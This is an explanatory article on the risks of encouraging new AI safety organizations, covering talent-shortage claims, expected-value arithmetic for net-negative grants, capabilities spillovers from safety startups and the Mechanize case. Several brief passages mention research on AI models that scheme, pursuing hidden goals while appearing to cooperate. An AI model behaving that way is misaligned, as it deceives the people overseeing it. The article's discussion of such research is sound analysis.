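# Downside risks of encouraging people to found new AI safety organizations

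## What are founder programs for AI safety, and why do people want more organizations?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially a global catastrophe. Teams inside the large AI companies do part of this work, and independent organizations, many of them small, do much of the rest. Founder programs, such as incubators and accelerators, help people start these organizations by providing co-founder matching, advice, contacts or money. Several are running in 2026, and the field's largest funder has opened its own call for founders. The people behind these efforts think AI safety has too few organizations. Critics, including some who like the programs, reply that a new organization can also do harm, so encouraging people to found one carries risks.

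### What the organizations do

AI safety organizations do quite different kinds of work. Research groups such as Redwood Research look for ways to understand and control AI systems. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Apollo Research, for instance, studies whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Policy and advocacy groups work on how governments should regulate AI and try to persuade officials and the public. Security and assurance companies sell tools for protecting AI systems or checking how they behave.

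New organizations are often narrower than these headings suggest. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lists projects from its past participants, including one that defends AI systems against tampering with their training data and another that tracks undeclared computing power so that countries could verify a future treaty on AI. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) compares the whole effort to the institutions around older industries, such as accident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance, and says that AI had no equivalent until recently.

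### What a founder program supplies

Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety research organizations, originally planned a typical founder program. Participants would spend a month online learning skills and meeting one another, then two months in London trying out possible co-founders and working with mentors. Afterward, they would receive coaching and help with fundraising. They would not need to arrive with a team.

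Other programs start later in an organization's life or offer less. Catalyze is one of seven that come up most often, and most of them appear in the *Founder Toolkit*, a directory that the website AISafety.com published in spring 2026:

- Catalyze Impact offers co-founder matching, mentors and seed funding. Catalyze Impact took eleven organizations through its pilot program in London in the winter of 2024–25.
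- Seldon Lab runs a 12-week program in San Francisco for very young companies. Seldon Lab scheduled a demo day for the six teams of its second batch on April 16, 2026.
- Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit with a venture capital fund, makes grants, invests and incubates new projects. Two of its staff, Ross Matican and Mike McCormick, also mentor founders at the training program MATS.
- Fifty Years, an investment firm, runs 5050, a program of 12 to 14 weeks that helps scientists and engineers build AI safety startups.
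- The Future of Life Foundation helps start organizations that aim to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.
- Entrepreneur First, a general startup incubator, created def/acc (short for "defensive acceleration") for companies that build protective technology. It is unclear whether def/acc is taking new founders in late 2026.
- Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, gives three to six founding teams desks, advice and introductions for six months. Constellation provides no money and takes no equity, and its next cohort begins in January 2027.

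These programs don't all define "safety" the same way. *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a running list on the forum LessWrong, includes a caution that def/acc will produce a wide variety of startups. Some may reduce the risk of catastrophe, while others might make diagnostic software or autonomous weapons.

Newer programs have made it easier to try founding an organization. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, brings pairs of potential co-founders to San Francisco for five days and can grant a promising pair up to $200,000 within two weeks. MATS, which had mainly been a fellowship for researchers, added a track for founders in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes 12 weeks of work with weekly guidance from people who have built organizations. To recruit founders, BlueDot now pays $2,000 for each referred person it accepts, and Coefficient Giving offers a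 bounty for referrals.

### The case for more organizations

Much of the argument for new organizations goes back to Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Hobbhahn had recently co-founded Apollo Research and admitted that this biased him. He claimed that existing organizations were turning away people good enough to contribute and were growing too slowly to absorb them. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as positions. The low figure counts people who could do meaningful work within a month of starting a job, and the high figure includes anyone who could do so within six months with decent mentoring.

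Hobbhahn acknowledged that he had no solid method for this estimate. He had read the applications to Apollo's first hiring round, seen people he rated highly fail to get into training programs or the big AI companies, and talked to others who were hiring. He gave no counts, because they would have revealed private information. The estimate is an informed guess from 2023 with a tenfold range, and the figure someone picks within that range depends mostly on how much training they are willing to count as normal.

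Hobbhahn also made an argument from scale, which he called speculative. At the time, between 100 and 500 people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo space program about 400,000. If alignment is about as hard as either, the field must grow roughly a thousandfold. One forecaster expected AI to transform the world in about 15 years, which would require tenfold growth every five years. Hobbhahn expected less time and wanted most of the growth early, so he arrived at tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations might manage tenfold growth in four years, but probably not in two. The weak point of the argument is the comparison with two giant engineering projects, since nobody knows whether adding more people would solve alignment.

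One reader of Hobbhahn's essay once preferred to enlarge existing organizations, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked at some of them. Large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's bad reputation hurts the others. Another reader wanted new teams to form inside established organizations, fully subordinate to their leaders, because each independent group is another place where something can go wrong. Coefficient Giving is now open to both approaches. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for founders recommend talking to people already working on a problem before starting anything, and invite proposals for new teams within existing organizations.

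In 2025, Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, used the program's growth rates to support the talent argument. Applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers MATS put to work was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, and growth of 1.25-fold a year would make it only about six times larger.

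These data are stronger evidence than Hobbhahn's guess, but they come from a single program. Applications also rise when a program becomes better known or when the same people apply to more places, and applying does not show that someone is a capable researcher. The slow growth in working researchers may partly reflect how many fellows MATS can train, which would be a reason to expand training before founding new organizations.

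In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS counted 527 alumni. A tenth had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By August, MATS said it had supported more than 630 researchers. The 80% figure seems somewhat at odds with the idea that trained people have nowhere to work. In 2023, Hobbhahn hoped that half of MATS fellows would someday find jobs immediately after the program, and thought the field was not even close. But the 80% also includes people who took longer to find work. Neither measure covers people who never got into a program, who were a large part of his complaint.

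By 2026 the argument for new organizations had shifted from a shortage of positions for people to a shortage of organizations for donors to fund. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, launched a Transformative AI Fund that year on the premise that "what's scarce is organizations." It cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new fortunes from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. She expects much of the early spending to go toward making the transition to advanced AI go well. Using that money requires organizations that can hire people and run projects, and these take time to build, so supporters want to start them before the money arrives. The estimate is a forecast of what donors will intend to give, and they may change their minds.

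MATS also sees a shortage, but of managers to carry out promising ideas. Another worry is that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both funding and staff, according to *Building the field of AI safety*.

The change is clearest at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Replying to Hobbhahn in 2023, its program officer for technical AI safety wrote that grants to start organizations often led to complications, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. Her team therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to found an organization than for funding the same person's studies or career change. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's staff now say they are more proactive in seeding organizations, and report approving $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation.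 Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization, and potentially more than $200 million to expand.

Almost everyone who makes this case has founded an organization, runs a founder program or funds new groups. The claim of a shortage therefore rests largely on the judgement of people who have already acted on it. This is no reason to dismiss them, since few other people see the applications.

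### From "there should be more" to "we should cause more"

Suppose they are right about the shortage. A founder program still needs a further argument, as a commenter named Joe pointed out in a long reply to Catalyze Impact's first announcement. Joe's reply separated three claims that are easy to run together:

- A great world would have many more AI safety organizations.
- If many new AI safety organizations start, the world will be better for it.
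- A program that causes more of them to start makes the world better.

Joe agreed with the claim about a great world and answered "maybe" to the other two. He still thought the program a good idea.

A great world might have many AI safety organizations because it has plenty of good research ideas, experienced leaders and patient funders. A program can add organizations without adding any of those, so founding more wouldn't necessarily bring us closer to that world. Similarly, a government can't make a poor country prosperous by handing out banking licenses, even though prosperous countries have many banks.

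Even if new organizations do good on average, a founder program should be judged only by the ones it causes to exist, which may differ from the average. Joe's guess was that making it easier to found organizations mostly produces more groups working on familiar problems, with plans that funders readily understand, because people still choose the easiest projects when everything gets a little easier. The most valuable organizations are probably among the hardest to create. He also expected impact to vary by a factor of a hundred or so between organizations, and to be negative for some. With that much variation, the number of organizations a program produces is a poor measure of how much good it does. For the same reason, a program that picks and advises founders well could improve the world even if the typical new organization did not.

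None of these arguments is based on a dataset. There is a little evidence on the narrower question of whether programs change what people do. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their career path. But people can misjudge what influenced them, and a changed career doesn't necessarily lead to a useful organization. EA Funds relies on the more specific claim that the number of people who try founding depends partly on how much the attempt costs. In its experience, a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. If so, programs and funders cause organizations to exist, and they share responsibility for what those organizations do.

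### Counterfactual impact, downside risk and net negative projects

A project's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a program persuades two software engineers, who would otherwise have stayed in ordinary jobs, to start a group that tests AI models for dangerous flaws. The group finds 12 flaws in its first year, but the companies that built the models would have found 10 of them anyway. Its counterfactual impact is the other two.

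Suppose the group also publishes a testing tool, and an AI company uses it to release a more powerful and less safe model several months early. If that harm outweighs the benefit of finding the two extra flaws, the project is net negative, meaning it does more harm than good overall. Downside risk is the chance that a project leaves the world worse than if nobody had started it, which differs from the chance that it achieves nothing. If the engineers had closed the group after a year without finding any flaws or publishing anything, they would have wasted some money but left AI about as safe as before.

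Funders of young organizations expect many harmless failures of this kind. EA Funds predicts that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing and that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. This approach works as long as the failed grants do little harm. Critics doubt that all of them will. They argue that a safety startup can speed up AI capabilities or drift from its mission, and that founders acting on their own can blunder in sensitive areas. New groups can also stretch the few senior people across too many organizations, and weak or failed groups can lower the quality of the field's work and damage the reputations of everyone else in it.

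## Why might a safety organization do worse than fail?

A safety organization can do harm that far exceeds the cost of its grant, mostly to people who never agreed to the risk. Funding one therefore differs from venture capital investing, although EA Funds thinks about its grants in a similar way. Venture capital firms expect most of the startups they back to fail, and they can accept this because they never lose more than they invest, while one big success can pay for dozens of failures.

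*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the risk of doing harm is greater when a problem is important and neglected. Setting back work on an important problem does more damage, and when few people work on something, each of them has more influence over how it goes. Many other ambitious projects can do no worse than fail. The guide's example is someone who writes a novel that no publisher wants and has only wasted some time.

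### Should founders be risk-averse?

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the skeptical, cautious people who worry most about AI are rarely the sort who launch companies. He wanted the field to attract more people who are comfortable with risk. Cleo Nardo, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Nardo argued that investors have good reason to like bold founders, because investors can lose only what they invest while their possible gains are unlimited. They also like contrarians, whose startups are less likely to fail for the same reasons as everyone else's. In AI safety, the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible good, so a funder can't expect a good return just because its projects are risky and different from one another.

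Suppose a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. An investor gains 10 if it goes well and loses a stake of 1 if it goes badly, for an average gain of 4.5. If the project could instead do 100 units of good or 100 of harm, the investor's average gain rises to 49.5. The project's average effect, counting all the harm, is zero in both cases. The investor benefits from the extra risk only because other people bear most of the loss.

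Kidd mainly disputed the size of the danger. He thought it relatively hard for a safety startup to do significant harm, especially enough to outweigh its expected benefits, because so much effort across the economy already goes into making AI more powerful. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company about the size of the French developer Mistral, for a toxic advocacy group, and possibly for Mechanize and Calaveras, two startups that sell material for training AI models.

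His reply works best against the worry about speeding up AI. One more small group may add very little when huge companies are already advancing it quickly. But the companies' size doesn't limit the harm from a badly written law or a safety test that wrongly reassures people.

### What harmful failures do to a portfolio

As an illustration, a funder might back a hundred organizations, each of which costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of producing 30 units of good. The average gain per organization is 0.10 × 30 − 1 = 2. About ten would succeed, producing about 300 units in total for a cost of 100, so the funder would come out about 200 ahead even though about ninety organizations achieved nothing.

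Now give each organization a chance *q* of causing 60 units of harm, which is twice the good that a success does:

average gain = 2 − 60*q*

The average reaches zero when *q* is 3.3%. At 5% it is −1. About five of the hundred organizations are then harmful, and their 300 units of harm more than cancel out all ten successes. The funder still has ten successes to show to donors, and may not know which five organizations did the damage. Backing more organizations doesn't help, because a larger portfolio only brings the result closer to the average, which is a loss here.

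The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If a harmful organization did 600 units of damage instead of 60, the break-even point would fall to 0.33%. Two funders could agree that *q* is 1% and still reach opposite conclusions, because the average gain is +1.4 if the harm is 60 and −4 if it is 600. Nardo and Kidd could both accept this arithmetic, but they disagree about which numbers to use.

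The arithmetic also doesn't account for whether organizations tend to go wrong together. Grants based on the same view of AI can all turn out badly if that view is wrong. In 2023, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety among other things, compared grantmaking to tossing many coins that are each slightly weighted toward a good result. With enough grants, the good results should outweigh the bad, though one terrible grant could cancel the gains from all the others. A funder may also make too few important grants for its luck to even out.

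### Can anyone measure the chance of harm?

In the discussion below his post, Kidd said he knew of about 150 organizations that promote AI safety and only two startups from the AI safety community that sold training material. Two in 150 is 1.3%, well under the break-even point of 3.3%, but he was sure that other harmful startups existed. Even if he had found them all, so small a sample would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 4.7%, which includes the break-even point.

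Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that Kidd had the wrong founders in mind. He sees the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind as the central examples. Counting those three companies as harmful raises the rate to 5 in 153, or 3.3%, which is almost exactly the break-even point. Companies that large could also do far more than 60 units of harm. Whether they have been harmful overall is a separate dispute. Some people argue that anyone who blames the safety movement for these companies should also credit it with creating a field in which people worry about catastrophe at all.

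Habryka also doubted that past rates would hold. Selling training environments to AI companies had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet that many more startups would sell them within a year or two. If he is right, *q* depends partly on what the market pays for, and a count of older organizations will underestimate *q*.

Another approach is to ask informed people to judge particular organizations. Kidd had praised Halcyon Futures for helping to launch seven organizations, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Transluce. One commenter was excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one, and confused or neutral about the other four. One in seven would be a very high *q*, but this is one person's impression of organizations that had barely started. Habryka suggested that a small panel of trusted outsiders judge in five years how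 things had gone. Using such a panel to judge a whole cohort of new organizations would provide better evidence than anything the two sides have now.

The panel would still have to work out what would have happened without each organization, which is difficult even when the direct effects look good. 80,000 Hours imagines a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passerby who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The student seems to have helped, but the pedestrian would have been better off with a doctor.

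Funders could at least review their own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund manager said in 2023 that the fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, but that it was working on this.

In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities released a formal model that compares AI projects with work on global health and animal welfare. By default, it gives a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if the project does make a difference, a 30% chance that the difference is for the worse. Together these give a *q* of about 1.1%, close to Kidd's count, but both figures are starting assumptions that users can change.

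The model is more useful for showing how fragile such estimates are. When it allowed for a long future, the average value of reducing extinction risk switched between positive and negative from run to run, even with 150,000 simulated outcomes. The average stabilized only after billions of simulations, because a few rare and enormous outcomes dominate the total. One reader of Rethink Priorities' estimates noticed that nearly all of them turned negative under risk-averse methods. Nardo's advice to be risk-averse could therefore rule out a lot of AI safety work, not just the work of reckless founders.

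### Is AI safety still a fragile field?

Some fields are easier to damage than others. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe because it is enormous, has a settled reputation and can often measure its successes. It thinks that AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends. It expects accidental harm to be most common in fields with these features:

- The field is new and lacks a reputation or direction.
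- People can't easily tell whether they are succeeding.
- Experts don't agree and the problem is hard to measure, so outsiders judge the field by the people in it.
- The field is in conflict with another group that could use its mistakes against it.
- Finding or spreading sensitive information can cause harm.
- Things are going unexpectedly well, so a random shock is more likely to make them worse.

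AI safety is no longer so new. It has laws, wealthy funders and a lot of public attention. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows that many people now want to work on AI policy. A single new group is therefore much less likely to set the direction of the whole field than it was ten years ago, although it could still set the direction of a specialty that only a handful of people work on.

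Feedback on an organization's impact remains poor. Claire Zabel, a funder, gave part of the reason in a 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, which discusses whether anyone could rate AI safety groups the way GiveWell rates charities. AI changes so quickly that impact estimates soon become outdated. A research topic can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose most of its value after an election.

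Experts also disagree about basic questions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that making individual AI systems behave as intended won't be enough for safety, which also requires continual adaptation as AI systems, people and institutions affect one another. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

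The field has opponents, and public attention gives them more to use against it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a violent attack motivated by the same writings about AI doom that inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. AI safety groups condemned the attack, while some members of the public celebrated it. Sensitive information is still a problem too, since a group that tests models for dangerous abilities may learn how to bring them out.

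Few people would say that things are going unexpectedly well. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of essays on the state of AI safety, answers "no" but takes the question itself as a sign that the mood has darkened. It also finds that most companies' safety policies turned out weaker than supporters had hoped, and that Anthropic had loosened its own. This somewhat weakens the case for caution about bold projects, because a random disturbance is less likely to make things worse if the world is already on course for a bad outcome.

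Four of the six features still clearly apply. The growth of the field has probably reduced the harm that an obscure research group can do, but it may have increased the harm from a public blunder, because more people are watching and governments are now making decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Does safety work help more often than it harms?

The argument about founders is part of a wider one about whether AI safety work does good at all. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is one of the work's most doubtful supporters. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined project could be 60% likely to do good or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49, and Karnofsky said "worse than 51/49."

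He gave the example of research on detecting whether an AI is scheming. The research might work, but it might also draw people away from a better method, convince them that the problem is closer to a solution than it is, or help some group control its AI well enough to seize power. Karnofsky was talking about effects on humanity over billions of years, and agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for narrower goals. Wiblin thought 60/40 was about right for how alignment and security work would look in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky still considers AI safety a great cause and is excited to work in it.

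The odds of success greatly affect how much the work is worth. Suppose a project would do as much good if it succeeded as harm if it failed. With a 51% chance of success, its average value is 2% of what it would be if success were certain. With a 60% chance, it is 20%. At 51%, the average would be negative if the chance of success had been slightly overestimated or the harm were slightly larger than the benefit.

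Karnofsky's remark prompted Schmied's (2026) *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, which covers the dangers he takes seriously. They include speeding up AI progress and safety-washing, which means presenting work as improving safety when it does little to help. Bad regulation could make things worse, and activists could turn people against the cause. AI systems might also come to resent attempts to control them, or might have interests that morally matter. Schmied put the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at about 60%, and said he would easily change his mind. He also sensed some overconfidence in the field's discussions, and thought it could make people too eager to act.

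Several of these dangers arise because protecting against one risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably does what people want will also help people with terrible aims. They think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but opposes stopping the research because badly aligned AI is dangerous too. In policy, a few AI companies are easier to regulate than many, but leaving a powerful technology with only a few companies is also dangerous.

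Another argument applies especially well to startups. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, divides safety problems into those that company leaders and officials can easily understand and those they can't. They are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving it can bring the release forward and leave less time for the problems they don't notice. Startups tend to work on problems that customers recognize, because customers don't pay to fix problems they can't see. The argument's weak point is its assumption that companies would delay a release until they had solved the problems they understand.

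The Long-Term Future Fund manager was a little more optimistic than Karnofsky, but doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of being net positive. He warned readers not to rely on his exact figures. He reasoned that a grant to influence one bill or investigate one flaw in a model helps only if a long chain of guesses is right. In *Quotes*, the compiler goes further and doubts that anyone can tell whether the good effects outweigh the bad without making an arbitrary choice. If so, no formula like 2 − 60*q* can settle whether to fund an organization.

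Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had earlier given the best reply to this kind of worry. When a reader asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and explain why, he readily answered that he might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of things that weren't true, or given cover to irresponsible projects. But he thought that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, the chance that the work doesn't matter is usually much more important than the chance that it does net harm.

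Christiano argued that changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so people seldom do it by accident. Even if he spent all his time trying to speed up AI, he would be a small part of a huge industry, whereas he was a much larger part of the effort to make AI safe. Any speedup his safety work caused as a side effect would be smaller still. His questioner objected that people who are right about AI safety must understand some things that the rest of the industry has missed, which could give them much more influence than you would expect from their numbers.

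Christiano and Karnofsky disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Christiano also guessed that about half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in the end, through unforeseeable consequences. But any project might cause unforeseeable harm, so it gives a founder no reason to choose one project over another. Christiano objected to people who let a specific, predictable harm outweigh everything else without checking how large it was likely to be.

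He made an exception for people who seek political power or try to undermine others' plans. Kidd's exception for toxic advocacy groups is similar, and 80,000 Hours also singles out AI policy. So people who disagree about the average organization mostly agree that *q* is highest for organizations that try to influence governments and the public. Technical groups also carry some of this risk. Karnofsky expects almost all AI work to have some effect on policy, because research findings will influence how hard officials think the problem is and what they try to do about it.

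## Can a safety startup speed up AI capabilities?

A safety startup can speed up AI capabilities without training its own models. It might invent a safety method that also makes models more capable, sell AI developers something they use in training, make customers more willing to buy AI, or teach skills to staff who then leave to build more powerful systems. Researchers call such a side effect a capabilities externality. If powerful AI arrives sooner, researchers and governments have less time to learn how to keep it safe.

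Nobody has measured how much safety startups have sped up AI capabilities. The effect is probably tiny for most of them. It could be large for a company whose product is meant to make AI more capable, or for one whose safety method every developer copies.

### Safety methods that also improve models

The best-known example of safety research that also advanced capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. This training makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers but also better at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

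Evaluations can also speed up capabilities. Suppose a startup wants to know whether a model could break into a computer network on its own. A model by itself only produces text, so the startup has to build an agent by adding software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and try again after an error. A poorly built agent would make the model look safer than it is, so the startup has good reason to build the best agent it can. If it then publishes the agent, anyone can use it to do more with the same model.

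*There should be more AI safety orgs*, by Marius Hobbhahn, gives two examples of safety work that can also advance AI capabilities. One is building agents for evaluations, and the other is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If a researcher discovers why a model loses track of long arguments, developers can use that finding to improve the model.

Safety and capabilities work overlap most in startups that automate safety research. An AI that can plan and run safety experiments can probably do the same for experiments on making models stronger. Coordinal Research works on this kind of automation, and one of the people building it wrote *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* after three years of going back and forth about whether to found a company. The writer had heard objections to almost every idea, including that a company that tests models was doing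 AI developers' work for them and that automated research was just capabilities work. Sometimes the same person gave the opposite opinion a month later.

### Products that developers use in training

Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This training requires environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to grade them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains in capabilities to developers using more computing power for this training. A startup that sells good environments is therefore supplying one of the main inputs to capabilities progress.

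In *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, Palazzolo reports that AI developers pay startups to copy popular programs such as Excel and Salesforce so that models can practice using them. Fleet, one of these startups, was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of around $750 million.

A safety startup could move into this market without changing its technology much. For example, it might build a simulated company, with email and a payroll system, to test whether an AI agent will leak people's salaries. A customer might then ask for a version that also scores how quickly and accurately the agent completes the payroll. Developers could use that version to train agents that are better at office work, and it would probably sell better than the original safety test.

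Some companies advertise work on both capabilities and alignment. In Y Combinator's profile *Polymath*, a startup that makes environments says it focuses on improving "long-horizon agent capabilities and alignment," where "long-horizon" refers to tasks that take a long time. It also builds environments for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create better AI systems. Funders can't learn much about such a company's likely effects from the word "alignment" in its description.

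### More demand for AI

Safety products can also make AI easier to sell. Suppose a bank has kept AI agents away from its accounts because they sometimes send money to the wrong person. A startup sells it software that catches these mistakes, so the bank buys thousands of agents. Each agent is now less dangerous, but the AI developer can spend the bank's money on training its next model.

AE Studio's *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) lists greater demand for AI as one way a safety startup could do harm. AE Studio, a consulting company that hoped to launch its own alignment startups, responded that these startups might attract money and staff that would otherwise have gone to companies that ignore alignment. Total spending on capabilities might then not rise. This is plausible if investors have already decided how much to put into AI, but less so if a promising safety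 startup persuades them to move money into AI from other investments.

AE Studio also predicted that customers would eventually prefer reliable, aligned systems. If so, the most commercially successful safety startups may also increase demand for AI the most.

### Staff who move to AI developers

An engineer may spend two years at a safety startup learning to build and test AI agents, then join an AI developer's product team. Hobbhahn acknowledged how easily this could happen when he addressed a different worry, that new organizations would keep talented people away from safety teams at the big AI companies. He said the big companies had so much more money, status and computing power that they could probably hire anyone they wanted, which is reassuring only if the people they hire go on to work on safety.

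Hobbhahn also thought a shortage of safety jobs might push more people straight into capabilities work. The effect of a new organization therefore depends on what its staff would have done otherwise. If the engineer already had an offer from an AI developer, the startup may have kept her away from capabilities work for two years. If she would have stayed at an insurance company, the startup has trained her for a capabilities job she would not otherwise have taken.

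### Mechanize

Safety researchers often have Mechanize in mind when they discuss these risks. The company sells training environments, and its founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Critics complained that the founders had used knowledge, contacts and reputations gained in a group close to the safety field to speed up AI. Mechanize isn't an example of a safety startup going wrong, though, because it didn't come out of a founder program and has never presented itself as a safety company.

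Seven people founded Epoch in 2022, including Tamay Besiroglu and Hobbhahn. In its founding announcement, Epoch said it would try to clarify when and how AI might transform society, and that it worked closely with Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Forecasts of this kind of change help people decide how urgently to prepare, but they also help anyone who wants to know which investments will improve AI fastest.

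In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (April 17, 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil said they would build the simulated workplaces, tests and training data needed for "the full automation of the economy." They noted that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. They argued that automating all this labor could produce vast abundance, much higher living standards and goods nobody can yet imagine, and wanted this to happen as soon as possible.

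The founders also expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs rather than from a few AI geniuses making discoveries. One of them had recently said that AI with general human-level abilities was 30 to 40 years away. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear that slightly faster progress will cause a catastrophe before anyone is ready.

Mechanize started with software engineering, where work is relatively easy to check. As The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* explains, each of its environments consists of an instruction, a working body of code and a grader. One engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly making sure the grader is fair and hard to cheat. Mechanize sells the environments to leading AI developers rather than training models itself. A developer's model might have to add a feature to a program or find out why it keeps crashing,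 and its grades become rewards in training.

The founders wanted to train AI agents to do much more than write code. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes simulated offices with inboxes, browsers and the messaging program Slack. Besiroglu compared these offices to "a very boring video game." According to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), Mechanize released a test in May 2026 that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program that can run games made for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld console.

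Fortune reported that after Mechanize's launch, social media users ridiculed Besiroglu and questioned Epoch's integrity. One of the founders complained that a prominent member of the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety, had called him a "sellout and traitor" simply for co-founding an AI startup. Someone replied that the founders' alleged offense was accepting money from people who wanted to make AI safer and then using the results to speed up AI development, not founding a startup. This critic admitted not knowing which results, if any, Mechanize was using.

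An Epoch employee defended the founders, arguing that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that a safety field that listened only to forecasters who agreed with it would end up in a bubble. Because Matthew Barnett, one of the founders, had been open about his unusual views, some readers concluded that the field should never have assumed Epoch shared its values. Funders can reasonably take that lesson, but they would still not know how to fund useful forecasts that only careful people will exploit.

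In *casebash's shortform*, casebash asked why the founders, if they were worried about stagnation, hadn't stayed at Epoch and waited to see whether progress really stalled. casebash suspected that they didn't want to miss the chance to profit from the AI boom. Another reader called this a strawman. casebash was guessing at their motives, whereas the founders had publicly given their reasons for wanting automation soon.

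Mechanize did well commercially. It raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation, and by August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. According to The Next Web, Google would get a non-exclusive license to Mechanize's technology and hire some of its roughly 35 staff. The sum was for the license and the hiring together, not for buying the company.

Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had followed him. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The final price is unclear.

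It is hard to say how much Mechanize has sped up AI progress. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, the investor Jennifer Li said that all the big AI developers were already building environments themselves, though they also looked to outside suppliers because the work was so complex. Some of Mechanize's work would therefore have happened anyway.

Google's offer suggests that people who can do this work well are hard to replace, but a company may pay a lot just to catch up with its rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) notes that people generally considered Google's coding agents inferior to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Helping Google catch up wouldn't directly improve the best AI, but it could push the leaders to move faster.

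### Does a small budget make a startup harmless?

In 2023, Hobbhahn agreed that a new safety organization might turn to capabilities work, but thought the risk was low for many of them. Training and improving models was so expensive that an organization with less than about $50 million probably couldn't build one close to the most advanced models of the time.

This is still a good reply to the fear that a small safety group will secretly become the next OpenAI. But it doesn't address the wider worry about capabilities, because a startup can speed up the development of frontier models without training any itself. Mechanize's 2026 funding round was less than a fifth of Hobbhahn's threshold, and its customers paid for the training. A group that publishes a better agent or a cheaper training method needs even less money.

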